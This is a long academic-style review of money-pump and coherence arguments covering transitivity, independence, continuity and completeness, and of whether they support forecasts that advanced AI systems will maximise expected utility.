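On a roll of 1 to 4, she can't taste the difference between what X and Y give her. On a 5 or 6, X gives her three lumps instead of one. If she prefers a ticket that is sometimes better and never worse, she prefers X to Y. By the same reasoning, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X, so her preferences between the tickets form a cycle.

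Neither method works on a preferential gap. If the agent has a gap between A and C, making A a cent worse needn't make it prefer C, because a gap can survive small changes. The agent also can't call a ticket "never worse" if that ticket sometimes gives C where the other gives A. Without completeness, the pumps establish only what Gustafsson calls Strong Acyclicity: if an agent weakly prefers A to B, B to C, and so on down to some last option, it doesn't strictly prefer that last option to A. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C and has a gap between A and C meets this condition, but no utility function represents its preferences. Gustafsson therefore argues for completeness first, with a separate and more disputed pump, and then uses completeness to get transitivity. Anyone forecasting that AI systems will have transitive preferences has to do the same, because evidence that the systems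 will avoid cycles isn't enough.

### The package, the exploiter and the symptom

An agent that would accept each of several trades separately might reject them as a package. It can add up the three swaps, see that together they exchange A for A − 3¢, and refuse. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds this objection in a 1978 paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg and in Schick's paper. Rabinowicz finds the objection convincing against a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once.

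It is weaker when the offers come one after another. At offer 1, the agent has already considered where each choice leads. It would like to refuse all three offers and keep A, but that includes turning down C when it prefers C and nothing else is at stake. It can do so only if it can hold itself to a plan. Rabinowicz regards such self-control as a useful ability that people have in varying degrees, but denies that rationality requires it. Whether rationality requires it doesn't matter for a forecast about machines. If engineers can build the ability in, a machine could keep its cyclic preferences and avoid the loss.

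The agent could also refuse to deal with anyone it knows to be an exploiter. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that few people run Dutch-book schemes, and that anyone who sees one coming can decline to do business. Levy (2014) applies this point to money pumps in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly asks why arguments with such unrealistic assumptions should count in favour of acyclic preferences.

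This doesn't undermine Gustafsson's argument, which isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. But it counts against the forecast, because a machine that can easily avoid money pumps would be under little pressure to lose its cyclic preferences.

Avoiding them may be harder than it sounds, though. A rule against buying back what one has sold would stop the simple three-trade pump, but it wouldn't help at offer 1, where the agent has sold nothing. A rule against paying for nothing would save the agent the cent, but the agent would then swap A for B at offer 2 and finish with something it likes less than A − 1¢.

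An agent with cyclic preferences can lose out even when nobody exploits it. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes another problem in which backward induction leads such an agent to defeat itself. The agent can take A, or pass it up and take B, or pass that up and take C. If it passes up all three, it gets A with a bonus. But it prefers C even to A with the bonus, so it would take C at the last step. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the step before, and it prefers A to B, so it takes A straight away. It misses a bonus that it could have had by waiting, and refusing to deal with exploiters would not prevent this. How much such cases matter for a real system depends on how often its work presents choices in this order.

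Lewis himself argued that someone open to a Dutch book is irrational even if they never lose money, because they have two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. In a 2013 paper, Gustafsson made a similar argument about cycles without any trades. In his version, Mr. S., the professor with cyclic preferences, has to choose from all three jobs at once, and whichever he picks, he prefers another.

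Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying behind would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he may happily choose Rome. One can also remove his cycle by counting a cowardly stay at home as a different outcome from an ordinary one. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent can still choose reasonably from the whole set, but his money pump still works on such an agent because the trader offers only two options at a time.

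Even if Lewis is right that the losses are a symptom of a fault in the agent's preferences, this gives little support to the forecast, because a machine could avoid the losses without removing the fault. It would need another reason to remove the fault, such as the self-inspection that Omohundro described.

Such losses can also occur when nobody's preferences are faulty. Rabinowicz imagines a couple who share their possessions but make decisions separately. Suppose they own a portrait. The wife prefers a landscape to the portrait and the portrait to a still life, while the husband prefers the still life to the landscape. For a small fee each time, a dealer swaps the portrait for the landscape with her, the landscape for the still life with him, and the still life for the portrait with her. The couple have their portrait back but have paid three fees, though neither has cyclic preferences.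 A company that let several AI agents spend from one budget could lose money in the same way, and correcting any one agent's preferences might not prevent it.

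## Attitudes to risk and planning ahead

An agent can rank all its options without cycles and still violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky changes the figures to make the arithmetic easier. The first choice is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Losing a gamble pays nothing.

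Yudkowsky reports that most people take the sure sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. But a reader who looked up an analysis of the experiments replied that in 43% of the experiments, the most popular pair of choices was the one that maximises expected winnings, which here means choosing the chance of $27,000 both times.

The second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first choice and a 66% chance of getting nothing. Someone with a 34% chance of playing the 33/34 gamble has an overall chance of winning $27,000 of 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33. So by independence, anyone who prefers the sure $24,000 to the gamble must also prefer the 34% chance of $24,000 to the 33% chance of $27,000.

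It doesn't help to point out that a second fortune is worth less than the first. Give winning nothing a utility of 0. Taking the sure sum then implies

*u*($24,000) > 33/34 × *u*($27,000)

and multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × *u*($24,000) > 0.33 × *u*($27,000)

The second preference requires the opposite, so no utility function for money fits both.

Several readers of the essay replied that certainty is worth something in itself, or that they would hate having to explain how they gambled away $24,000. If so, "nothing, after turning down $24,000" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", and the choices may fit a utility function. Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), replies that even if regret explains why most people choose this way, we can imagine an agent that has the same preferences but cares only about the money, and a machine could easily be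 such an agent.

### Three planners

Yudkowsky's pump uses a switch with two settings, A and B, which starts at A. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, he looks at the switch five minutes later. He pays $24,000 if it is set to A, or $27,000 with probability 33/34 if it is set to B.

Before noon, the agent prefers the 33% chance of $27,000, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the die shows 34 or less, the agent now prefers the sure $24,000 and pays another cent to move the switch back, ending up two cents poorer than if it had left the switch alone. If the die shows more than 34, the agent is one cent poorer.

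This agent chooses myopically, one offer at a time, as the fruit buyer did. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who knows they would move the switch back after noon has no reason to pay to move it beforehand. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that argues for dropping the axiom, concludes that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. They are immune in the switch game, but Gustafsson has a money pump that works on them.

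With Yudkowsky's figures, the agent already holds a ticket with a 33% chance of winning $27,000. If the die shows 34 or less, a trader will offer to swap the ticket for $24,000 in cash. If the agent pays the trader a cent now, he will never make the offer.

```
Pay a cent to be rid of the trader?
 ├─ pay → 33% chance of $27,000, less 1¢
 └─ refuse → roll the die
              ├─ 35 to 100 → nothing
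              └─ 1 to 34 → swap the ticket for $24,000?
                            ├─ swap → $24,000
                            └─ keep → 33/34 chance of $27,000
```

The sophisticated agent predicts that it would swap, so refusing to pay would leave it with a 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers its present ticket minus a cent, so it pays to remove the later option to swap. Whatever the outcome, it ends up a cent poorer than if it had kept the same ticket by refusing both offers.

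A resolute agent decides at the start to keep the ticket, refuses both offers and loses nothing. The two games catch different planners:

| Planner | Switch game | Gustafsson's game |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays twice if the die shows 34 or less, once otherwise: a sure loss | Refuses to pay, then swaps if it gets the chance: no sure loss |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch at A: no loss | Pays to be rid of the trader: a sure loss |
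| Resolute | Pays once for the lottery it prefers and leaves the switch at B: no sure loss | Refuses both offers: no loss |

Gustafsson's pump requires a preference that reverses when the extra stage is added, but the independence axiom also forbids becoming indifferent at that point. Suppose the person who prefers Rome to Oslo is indifferent between the two raffle tickets. Gustafsson makes the Rome trip a cent worse. They still prefer it to Oslo, but a ticket for the worse trip is less attractive than the original Rome ticket, so by transitivity they now prefer the Oslo ticket to the new Rome ticket. This gives Gustafsson the reversal his pump needs. If they instead have a preferential gap between the tickets, he has to rule it out by completeness, so his full case for independence is no stronger than his case for completeness.

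Allais's original figures need a different argument. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and the agent chooses what the last eleven pay, either a sure $1 million or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Many people choose the sure million if the other 89 tickets all pay $1 million, but gamble if those 89 pay nothing. In Gustafsson's version, a coin toss decides which situation an agent with these preferences is in. On heads, the 89 tickets pay nothing and the agent holds the safe option. On tails, they pay $1 million and it holds the gamble. Either way, it prefers the other option and would pay, say, two cents to swap. But the swaps only move the gamble from tails to heads, so the overall chance of each prize stays the same and the agent is two cents poorer. An agent that foresees this pays one cent before the toss to prevent the swaps.

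The same money pump works on people who avoid unknown odds. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse.

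### Whether a choice should depend on the past

Gustafsson's prediction that the agent will swap rests on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the part of the decision tree the agent can still reach. Once the die has shown 12, the agent can no longer end up with one of the 66 losing numbers. By separability, it should then choose between $24,000 and the 33/34 gamble as it would if there had been no earlier stages.

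The economist Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* derives the independence axiom from this principle and a second condition, that an agent facing two decision trees with the same achievable consequences should end up with the same consequences in both, however different their shapes. Suppose that in one tree the agent chooses a ticket before the die roll, either a 34% chance of $24,000 or a 33% chance of $27,000. In the other, it chooses after the roll, and only if the die shows 34 or less, between a sure $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Viewed from the start, both trees offer the same two lotteries, so the agent must end up with the same lottery in each. By separability, its delayed choice must match the choice it would make if there had been no die. So if it takes the sure $24,000 over the gamble, it must take the 34% ticket over the 33%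 one. The same reasoning works for any options and any probability, so the agent must satisfy the independence axiom.

Hammond also derives completeness and transitivity, though completeness comes largely from his assumption that the agent always finds at least one option acceptable. He later derived similar axioms by requiring that an agent avoid regrettable consequences in every predictable circumstance.

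An agent that violates independence must therefore break one of Hammond's two conditions. The sophisticated agent breaks the condition about the shape of the decision tree, because it gets a different lottery if it has to choose later, while the resolute agent breaks separability.

Some economists and philosophers think separability should be given up. Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) argued that a risk the agent has run can still matter to it after the risk has passed without harm. The agent whose die showed 12 has already faced a 66% chance of getting nothing. It judges its remaining options as parts of the original lotteries, and since it preferred the 33% chance of $27,000 at the start, it still prefers to keep its ticket. The philosopher Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) developed the theory of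 resolute choice. Its chapter *Connections* describes resolute choice as a "pragmatically defensible solution" for agents whose evaluations of options don't fit expected utility.

It isn't obvious how a resolute agent turns down the trader's $24,000, and Gustafsson objects to several explanations. If the agent keeps the ticket while preferring the cash, he thinks it is irrational, because its preferences should already include everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it avoids exploitation by giving up the preferences he is criticising. If adopting the plan makes it unable to swap, it had an option at the start that his decision tree doesn't contain, and one can make that option too expensive to be worth taking. The agent might also care about sticking to its plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson asks why a past decision should matter when the reasons for it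 no longer apply.

These objections are reasonable if the question is whether resolute choice is rational but, as with cyclic preferences, they matter less for a forecast. A program that carried out the plan it made before the die roll would keep its ticket and pay nobody. Gustafsson could say that such a program doesn't face his tree, since it can't choose later on, but then nobody could use the tree to take its money.

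Thoma tries to settle the dispute by asking what the agent's ends are. Its attitudes to lotteries may be among them, so that it wants the sure $24,000 partly because it is sure. If so, taking the sure thing when it is offered again after the die roll serves the agent's ends. The agent did the best it could at each moment, and nobody has shown that it made a mistake. Or the agent may care only about how much money it ends up with. Then paying a cent for nothing is a mistake, but the agent can avoid it by keeping to its plan, because how it would rank the remaining lotteries on their own isn't one of its ends. Thoma concludes that the agent can rationally keep its Allais preferences in either case. She accepts that if the agent cares only about money, having separable preferences is one good way to avoid the loss. For a forecast, expected-utility maximisation is therefore one of at least two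 designs that would work.

### Rules for an agent that keeps to its plans

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits the Allais choices. If an option yields a better outcome H with probability *p* and a worse outcome L otherwise, its value is

*u*(L) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(H) − *u*(L)]

The function *r* gives the weight the agent puts on a probability *p* of doing better, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. An expected-utility maximiser has *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious agent knows the probabilities but gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose its utility equals its winnings in dollars, and that *r*(33/34) = 0.87, *r*(0.34) = 0.20 and *r*(0.33) = 0.19. In the first choice, the sure sum is worth 24,000 and the gamble 0.87 × 27,000 = 23,490, so the agent takes the sure sum. In the second, the 34% chance is worth 0.20 × 24,000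 = 4,800 and the 33% chance 0.19 × 27,000 = 5,130, so it takes the 33% chance of the larger prize. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a close relative, rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982. This theory keeps independence only between gambles whose outcomes are ranked in the same order.

The rule doesn't protect the agent from the trader. If the agent recalculates after the die shows 12, it values the cash at 24,000 and the ticket at 23,490, so it swaps. A sophisticated agent that uses this rule would pay up to $330 beforehand to keep the trader away, the difference between 5,130 and 4,800. To avoid these losses, the agent has to apply the rule once, to whole plans, and then keep to the best plan. *On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais choices on the grounds that a sure sum provides a floor, which isn't available when both options will probably pay nothing. That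 is a sensible reason for the initial choice, but the floor is available again once the die has shown 12. This defence therefore also depends on resolute choice, which the post recommends.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher, has a different reason for rejecting independence. Suppose an executor has to give a piano to one of two sisters who want it equally. Each sister's utility is 1 if she gets it and 0 if she doesn't. If the executor adds up their expected utilities, tossing a coin is no better than picking a sister, because the total is 1 in every case. Under Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", the executor multiplies them instead. Giving the piano to either sister for certain then scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the toss is better.

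This violates independence. The executor prefers the toss to giving the elder sister the piano. Mixing each option, at even odds, with giving the piano to the younger sister reverses this preference. The toss becomes a one-in-four chance for the elder, which scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, while giving the piano to the elder becomes a fair toss, which scores 0.25.

Suppose the executor tosses the coin and the elder sister wins. The younger sister might ask for another toss, since the executor prefers a toss to simply handing over the piano. By separability she is right, and she could say the same after every toss she lost. Most people would tell her that she has had her chance. This is probably the easiest case in which to accept that the past should affect a choice. A defender of expected utility can reply that getting the piano by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through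 favouritism. If fairness is part of the outcome, the executor's preferences satisfy independence again. But predicting the executor's choices would then require knowing that fairness is part of the outcome, which the axioms don't specify.

An agent can take geometric averages over chances, rather than over people, without violating independence. Suppose a bet raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but a win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. Someone who wants their wealth to grow over many rounds should refuse the bet. *On The Independence Axiom* borrows this kind of reasoning from a school called ergodicity economics and treats it as a violation of independence, because the right rule depends on whether gains multiply or add up. But ranking such bets by long-run growth is the same as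 ranking them by the expected logarithm of wealth, so an agent that does this is maximising expected utility.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, which mentions Garrabrant's counterexample, argues against separability by appealing to updateless choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything, even when it has since learned that the policy will leave it worse off. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, an agent that considers only what it can still get will refuse, so it does worse on average than an updateless agent, which pays and so violates separability.

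The example counts against using separability as a premise about every capable agent, at least where others can predict what the agent will do. *On Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that such problems may be more common than one would expect. The example doesn't count against independence, because the updateless agent maximises expected dollars. The agent that refuses also doesn't suffer a sure loss.

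*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes designing AI systems to violate independence for the sake of safety. The AI would have duties, such as a duty not to kill, that outweigh any amount of other value. It would compare its options by how seriously they are expected to violate its duties, round the results, and use expected value to choose between options that tie. The rounding would allow it to drive to the supermarket despite the tiny risk of killing someone.

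In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will result in many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling will only frighten her. Ronnie's duty would forbid him to pull if he knew the loaded chamber was next, and he would have no reason to pull if he knew an empty one was. But if he doesn't know which is next, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, the lives at stake favour pulling.

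Barrington argues that an absolutist AI would not be prone to irrational behaviour. Given separability, though, Ronnie faces the same problem as the ticket holder. If someone is about to tell him which chamber is next, he can predict that he won't pull the trigger, whatever he hears. He currently thinks pulling it is better, so if he is sophisticated he will pay not to be told. A resolute Ronnie could listen for free and pull the trigger anyway, but if he heard that the loaded chamber was next, he would knowingly kill Amber, which the constraint was meant to prevent.

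Barrington does let the past matter elsewhere. An AI might split one forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. To prevent this, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has taken some of the risk, so that what it may do next depends on earlier risks that did not materialise.

### Paying to avoid any risk at all

Without the rounding, an absolute duty not to kill would violate continuity. An agent that puts avoiding some catastrophe absolutely first will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. An expected-utility maximiser won't pay once the risk is small enough. If it considers the catastrophe as bad as losing £10 million, and values each pound equally, it won't pay a penny to avoid a risk smaller than one in a billion.

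Gustafsson argues for continuity by showing that an agent that violates it will make a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. In a mirror-image case, the agent makes a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. Neither payment is a sure loss. In the first case, the agent is better off for paying if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, so paying isn't a dominated strategy. Gustafsson admits that his principle against such payments may be less plausible than the principle against sure losses. One could object that a small payment is worth making if the catastrophe is infinitely bad. He replies that the agent should then pay any finite sum to reduce the risk by any amount, which he considers fanatical. An agent with this policy may be fanatical, but it can still be very hard to exploit. Hammond's theorem doesn't establish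 continuity either, because he has to add it as a separate premise.

Bales considers three ways to repair the exploitability argument. The first is to claim that advanced AI will avoid these near-exploitations as well as sure losses, which he doubts. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to exploit such an AI by promising it an infinite benefit for £100. But the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying, and whether another use of the £100 was more likely to bring about an infinite benefit. Bales thinks another use probably would be.

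His second repair is to drop continuity and use a formal model that doesn't require it, but he worries that such models allow so many kinds of preferences that they would predict little. The third is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation would force an AI to satisfy it. Bales thinks this third option is worth taking seriously.

The second repair may preserve more of the prediction than Bales fears. If an agent satisfies the other three axioms but puts one concern absolutely above the rest, it maximises expected value for that concern and considers the others only to break ties. Exact ties would be rare, since almost anything an agent does slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe. So it would usually act like an expected-utility maximiser with a single concern, and would never drive to the supermarket. To be useful for anything else, it would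 need to disregard tiny risks, and Barrington's way of doing that violates independence.

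## Incomplete preferences

Gustafsson relies on completeness when he argues for transitivity and independence, so his case for expected utility depends on whether preferential gaps also lead to sure losses. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He doubted that a rational person must have a definite ranking of every pair of lotteries.

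### Gaps and indifference

Thornley's example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The album's owner prefers neither to the other. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this, although she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, as most people are between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, she would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

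No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same number as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, while giving the egg with a dollar a higher number than the egg. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a similar example in which someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function can still represent the agent's preferences by treating every lack of preference as a tie.

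The owner has to choose something, but taking the album once wouldn't show whether she prefers it, is indifferent, or has a gap in her preferences. Repeated choices reveal more. In another of Thornley's examples, an ice-cream shop has pistachio and mint on Monday, and he sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. On Tuesday it has pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and again he picks either. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he always takes the mint with chips over plain mint. An observer could detect this gap from his choices alone. So gaps are possible even if preferences are only tendencies to choose, which is how the exploitability argument defines them. Still, a program that settled every such choice in favour of pistachio would appear to prefer pistachio.

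### More than one utility function

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that no single function can. The agent prefers A to B only if every function in the set gives A a higher number than B. Suppose the owner has two functions, *u*₁, which puts more weight on what things would sell for, and *u*₂, which puts more weight on what they mean to her.

| Option | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|
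| Egg | 10 | 2 |
| Egg and a dollar | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Album | 1 | 9 |

She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone because both functions rank it higher. She has a gap between the egg and the album because the functions rank them in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. If each further dollar adds another 0.1 to both numbers, it would take more than $70 for both functions to rank the egg with the money above the album.

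She prefers one lottery to another only if it has higher expected utility under both functions, like a committee of two expected-utility maximisers who must agree. Lederman notes that most work on incomplete preferences under uncertainty uses representations of this kind, and that all of them imply independence. The owner therefore violates completeness but not independence.

### A pump that doesn't force anyone

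The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. It needs an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent can't rank against either. Here the owner starts with the egg:

```
Offer 1: swap the egg for the album?
 ├─ refuse → egg
 └─ accept → Offer 2: swap the album for the egg less a dollar?
              ├─ refuse → album
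              └─ accept → egg less a dollar
```

If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg she could have kept and one dollar less. Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it, because at each offer she has no preference between accepting and refusing. The fruit buyer, by contrast, prefers to accept every trade the trader proposes. If the owner tossed a coin to decide on each offer, she would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

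A forecast depends on whether a capable agent would accept both offers, though one could argue that rational preferences shouldn't even permit a sure loss.

Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the owner has given up the egg for the album, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

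He also argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, can use backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It saw this choice coming, so it wouldn't have turned down X if it preferred X to both. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. Taking Z instead would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, so it would never have turned X down. The same reasoning works for any number of options.

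The agent also has to remember what it has turned down, and the policy can give bad results if the agent doesn't know what is coming. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album and a thief unexpectedly steals the album. A dealer then offers to sell her the egg for a dollar. She would like to accept, but the policy forbids it because she earlier turned down the chance to keep both the egg and the dollar. Read strictly, the policy also forbids her to go home with nothing.

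Thornley answers that when an agent lacks foresight, we can blame its losses on ignorance instead of on its preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but a forecast has to cover machines that don't know what offers are coming. Thornley later became less convinced that one can assume this foresight when forecasting advanced AI. The agent in question prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Without foresight, it might pick C over A, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. The policy would stop it at the first swap, because it has turned down A and likes B less than A. But it would then have to keep C, though it prefers B.

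### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replaces the prohibition with a tie-breaking rule and proves that agents that follow it avoid such losses. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit either.

The rule builds on one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent rules out every option it likes less than some other option, and then every option it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. Any remaining option is acceptable. Choosing this way avoids pumps that force each step, as long as the agent's preferences satisfy Strong Acyclicity. Petersen proves that when no chance is involved, such pumps fail even against an agent that considers one offer at a time.

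To avoid pumps in which each step is permitted but not required, the agent applies Bradley's rule to whole plans and then breaks ties by looking back. If several plans are acceptable now, it drops any that was unacceptable earlier, provided that another of them was acceptable at that time. At offer 2, the owner finds both the album and the egg less a dollar acceptable. At the start, when she could still keep the egg, a plan ending with the album was acceptable but a plan ending with the egg less a dollar was not, so she keeps the album. Because the tie-breaking rule only chooses among acceptable plans, it never makes her choose something she likes less. After the theft, it would let her accept the dealer's offer.

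Petersen proves that an agent using this rule is invulnerable both if it uses backward induction and if it picks an acceptable plan afresh at each step. The second result requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The backward-induction result doesn't require this, so it covers some problems in which others predict the agent's choices. No separate proof is needed for a resolute agent, because it never carries out a plan that it considered inferior at the start. Both proofs for cases involving uncertainty assume that the agent's preferences don't change.

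The first premise of the exploitability argument is therefore false as it stands. An agent can have incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent, without being open to a sure loss.

Yudkowsky's plan to complete cycles by swapping unranked goods works on an agent that accepts every trade it has no preference against. But the owner has no reason to accept every such trade, and under Petersen's rule she refuses the swap that would complete the cycle. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent without being dominated. The owner's behaviour is an example, since no utility function fits her choices and she never loses a dollar.

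A cruder defence would be to refuse every trade between unranked goods, but an agent that did so could miss a free gain. Suppose a dealer offers an album for the owner's egg, and will then give back the egg and a dollar for the album. An owner who refuses the first swap misses the dollar. An owner who follows Petersen's rule won't keep the egg, because making both swaps would leave her with the egg and a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone. She makes the first swap and ends up with either the album or the egg and a dollar.

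### Do the gaps survive?

Some critics think an agent that follows such a policy has in effect completed its preferences. Once the owner has given up the egg, she reliably chooses the album over the egg less a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album. One commenter argued that after running for long enough, an agent would have faced so many choices that its preferences would look complete.

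Thornley replied that this depends on what we mean by a preference. If reliably choosing one thing over another counts as preferring it, the owner does acquire preferences as she goes. But we might also require that she take opportunities to make the preferred outcome more likely, and she can follow the policy without doing that. He also thinks it matters whether an agent has to complete its preferences at the start or only when it meets choices arranged like a money pump.

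Petersen uses "trammelling" for the process by which an agent's past choices narrow its set of acceptable options, and tries to measure how far this can go. Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices are coming. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but we can't infer that it preferred that one, and tomorrow it may walk the other way.

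Trammelling can happen when the agent discovers choices it hadn't considered. Petersen proves that it doesn't happen if the new choices only lead to outcomes that were already available. If new outcomes appear, trammelling is limited. Suppose the outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same group but never two from different groups. Then its choice between the best outcomes of the different groups will always remain open.

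Petersen's limit applies only if no option can be ranked against options in two different groups. The owner's preferences don't meet this condition, because she can rank the egg with $100 against both the egg and the album, but can't rank the egg against the album. Most people's preferences probably have similar gaps, which the limit doesn't cover.

A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start, because the agent first picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that one run doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Suppose an agent has to choose between A, A+ and B, where A+ is a better version of A and B is unranked against both. It might choose B, but it might choose A+ if it faced the same choice again, so we can't say that it prefers B. We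 also can't say that it is indifferent between A+ and B, because it might still choose A+ if we improved B slightly.

Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that if a utility function can explain whatever the agent did after the fact, we might as well build an agent with that utility function. This gives an engineer good reason to doubt that gaps in preferences are useful, but it doesn't support a forecast of complete preferences, which would need evidence that systems with gaps will lose them.

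### Contracts between subagents

The most serious argument that agents will lose their incomplete preferences treats a system with gaps in its preferences as a group of smaller agents. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) that the world's financial markets don't maximise any utility function. A market of utility-maximising traders isn't exploitable, but its final state depends on the order of trades. Once it has reached one of several possible final states, there may be no trade to another that every trader would accept. So the market as a whole has incomplete preferences, and its traders are subagents, each with a utility function and a veto.

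Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell argued that such subagents would often do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Some figures from Lederman show how this could work. Suppose one subagent wants only apples and the other wants only oranges. A fair coin will decide which offer they get. On heads, they can gain four apples and lose two oranges. On tails, they can gain four oranges and lose two apples. If they wait for the toss, one of them will veto the trade either way. But before the toss they can compare whole plans:

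| Plan | Expected change in apples | Expected change in oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept on heads only | +2 | −1 |
| Accept on tails only | −1 | +2 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |

Both subagents prefer accepting either offer to refusing both, so they have a reason to sign a contract. After the toss, one of them will regret signing, but they will trade anyway if the contract binds them. The system then behaves as if it valued an apple and an orange equally, which fills the gap in its preferences.

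A single agent without literal subagents will also prefer to accept either offer if it compares lotteries with two utility functions, one for apples and one for oranges. Petersen's rule then forbids it to refuse both but still permits the other three plans, so part of the gap remains. Petersen concludes that an agent won't complete all its preferences, and that what matters is whether the important gaps disappear.

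More of the forecast holds with the contracts than this may suggest. If the agent can also toss coins to choose between plans, any plan that no other plan beats for both fruits is best for some weighted average of apples and oranges, by the same geometry as in the complete class theorem. So in each run, the agent will act like an expected-utility maximiser that picked its weights at the start, perhaps at random. An observer couldn't predict the weights, but could predict that the agent won't choose a plan when another would give it more of both fruits.

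### Outcomes and averages

The case for the contract depends on its average outcome, but the agent will actually end up with either four more apples and two fewer oranges, or the reverse. It prefers neither to what it has now, and Lederman thinks it shouldn't prefer a lottery between them either. He proposes a principle called Negative Dominance: an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent that follows this principle won't prefer the contract to what it has now, so it has no reason to give up the gap in its preferences.

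But Lederman proves that when an agent has gaps of this kind, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. We assume the agent is indifferent to a fair gamble in one fruit, such as an even chance of winning or losing four apples.

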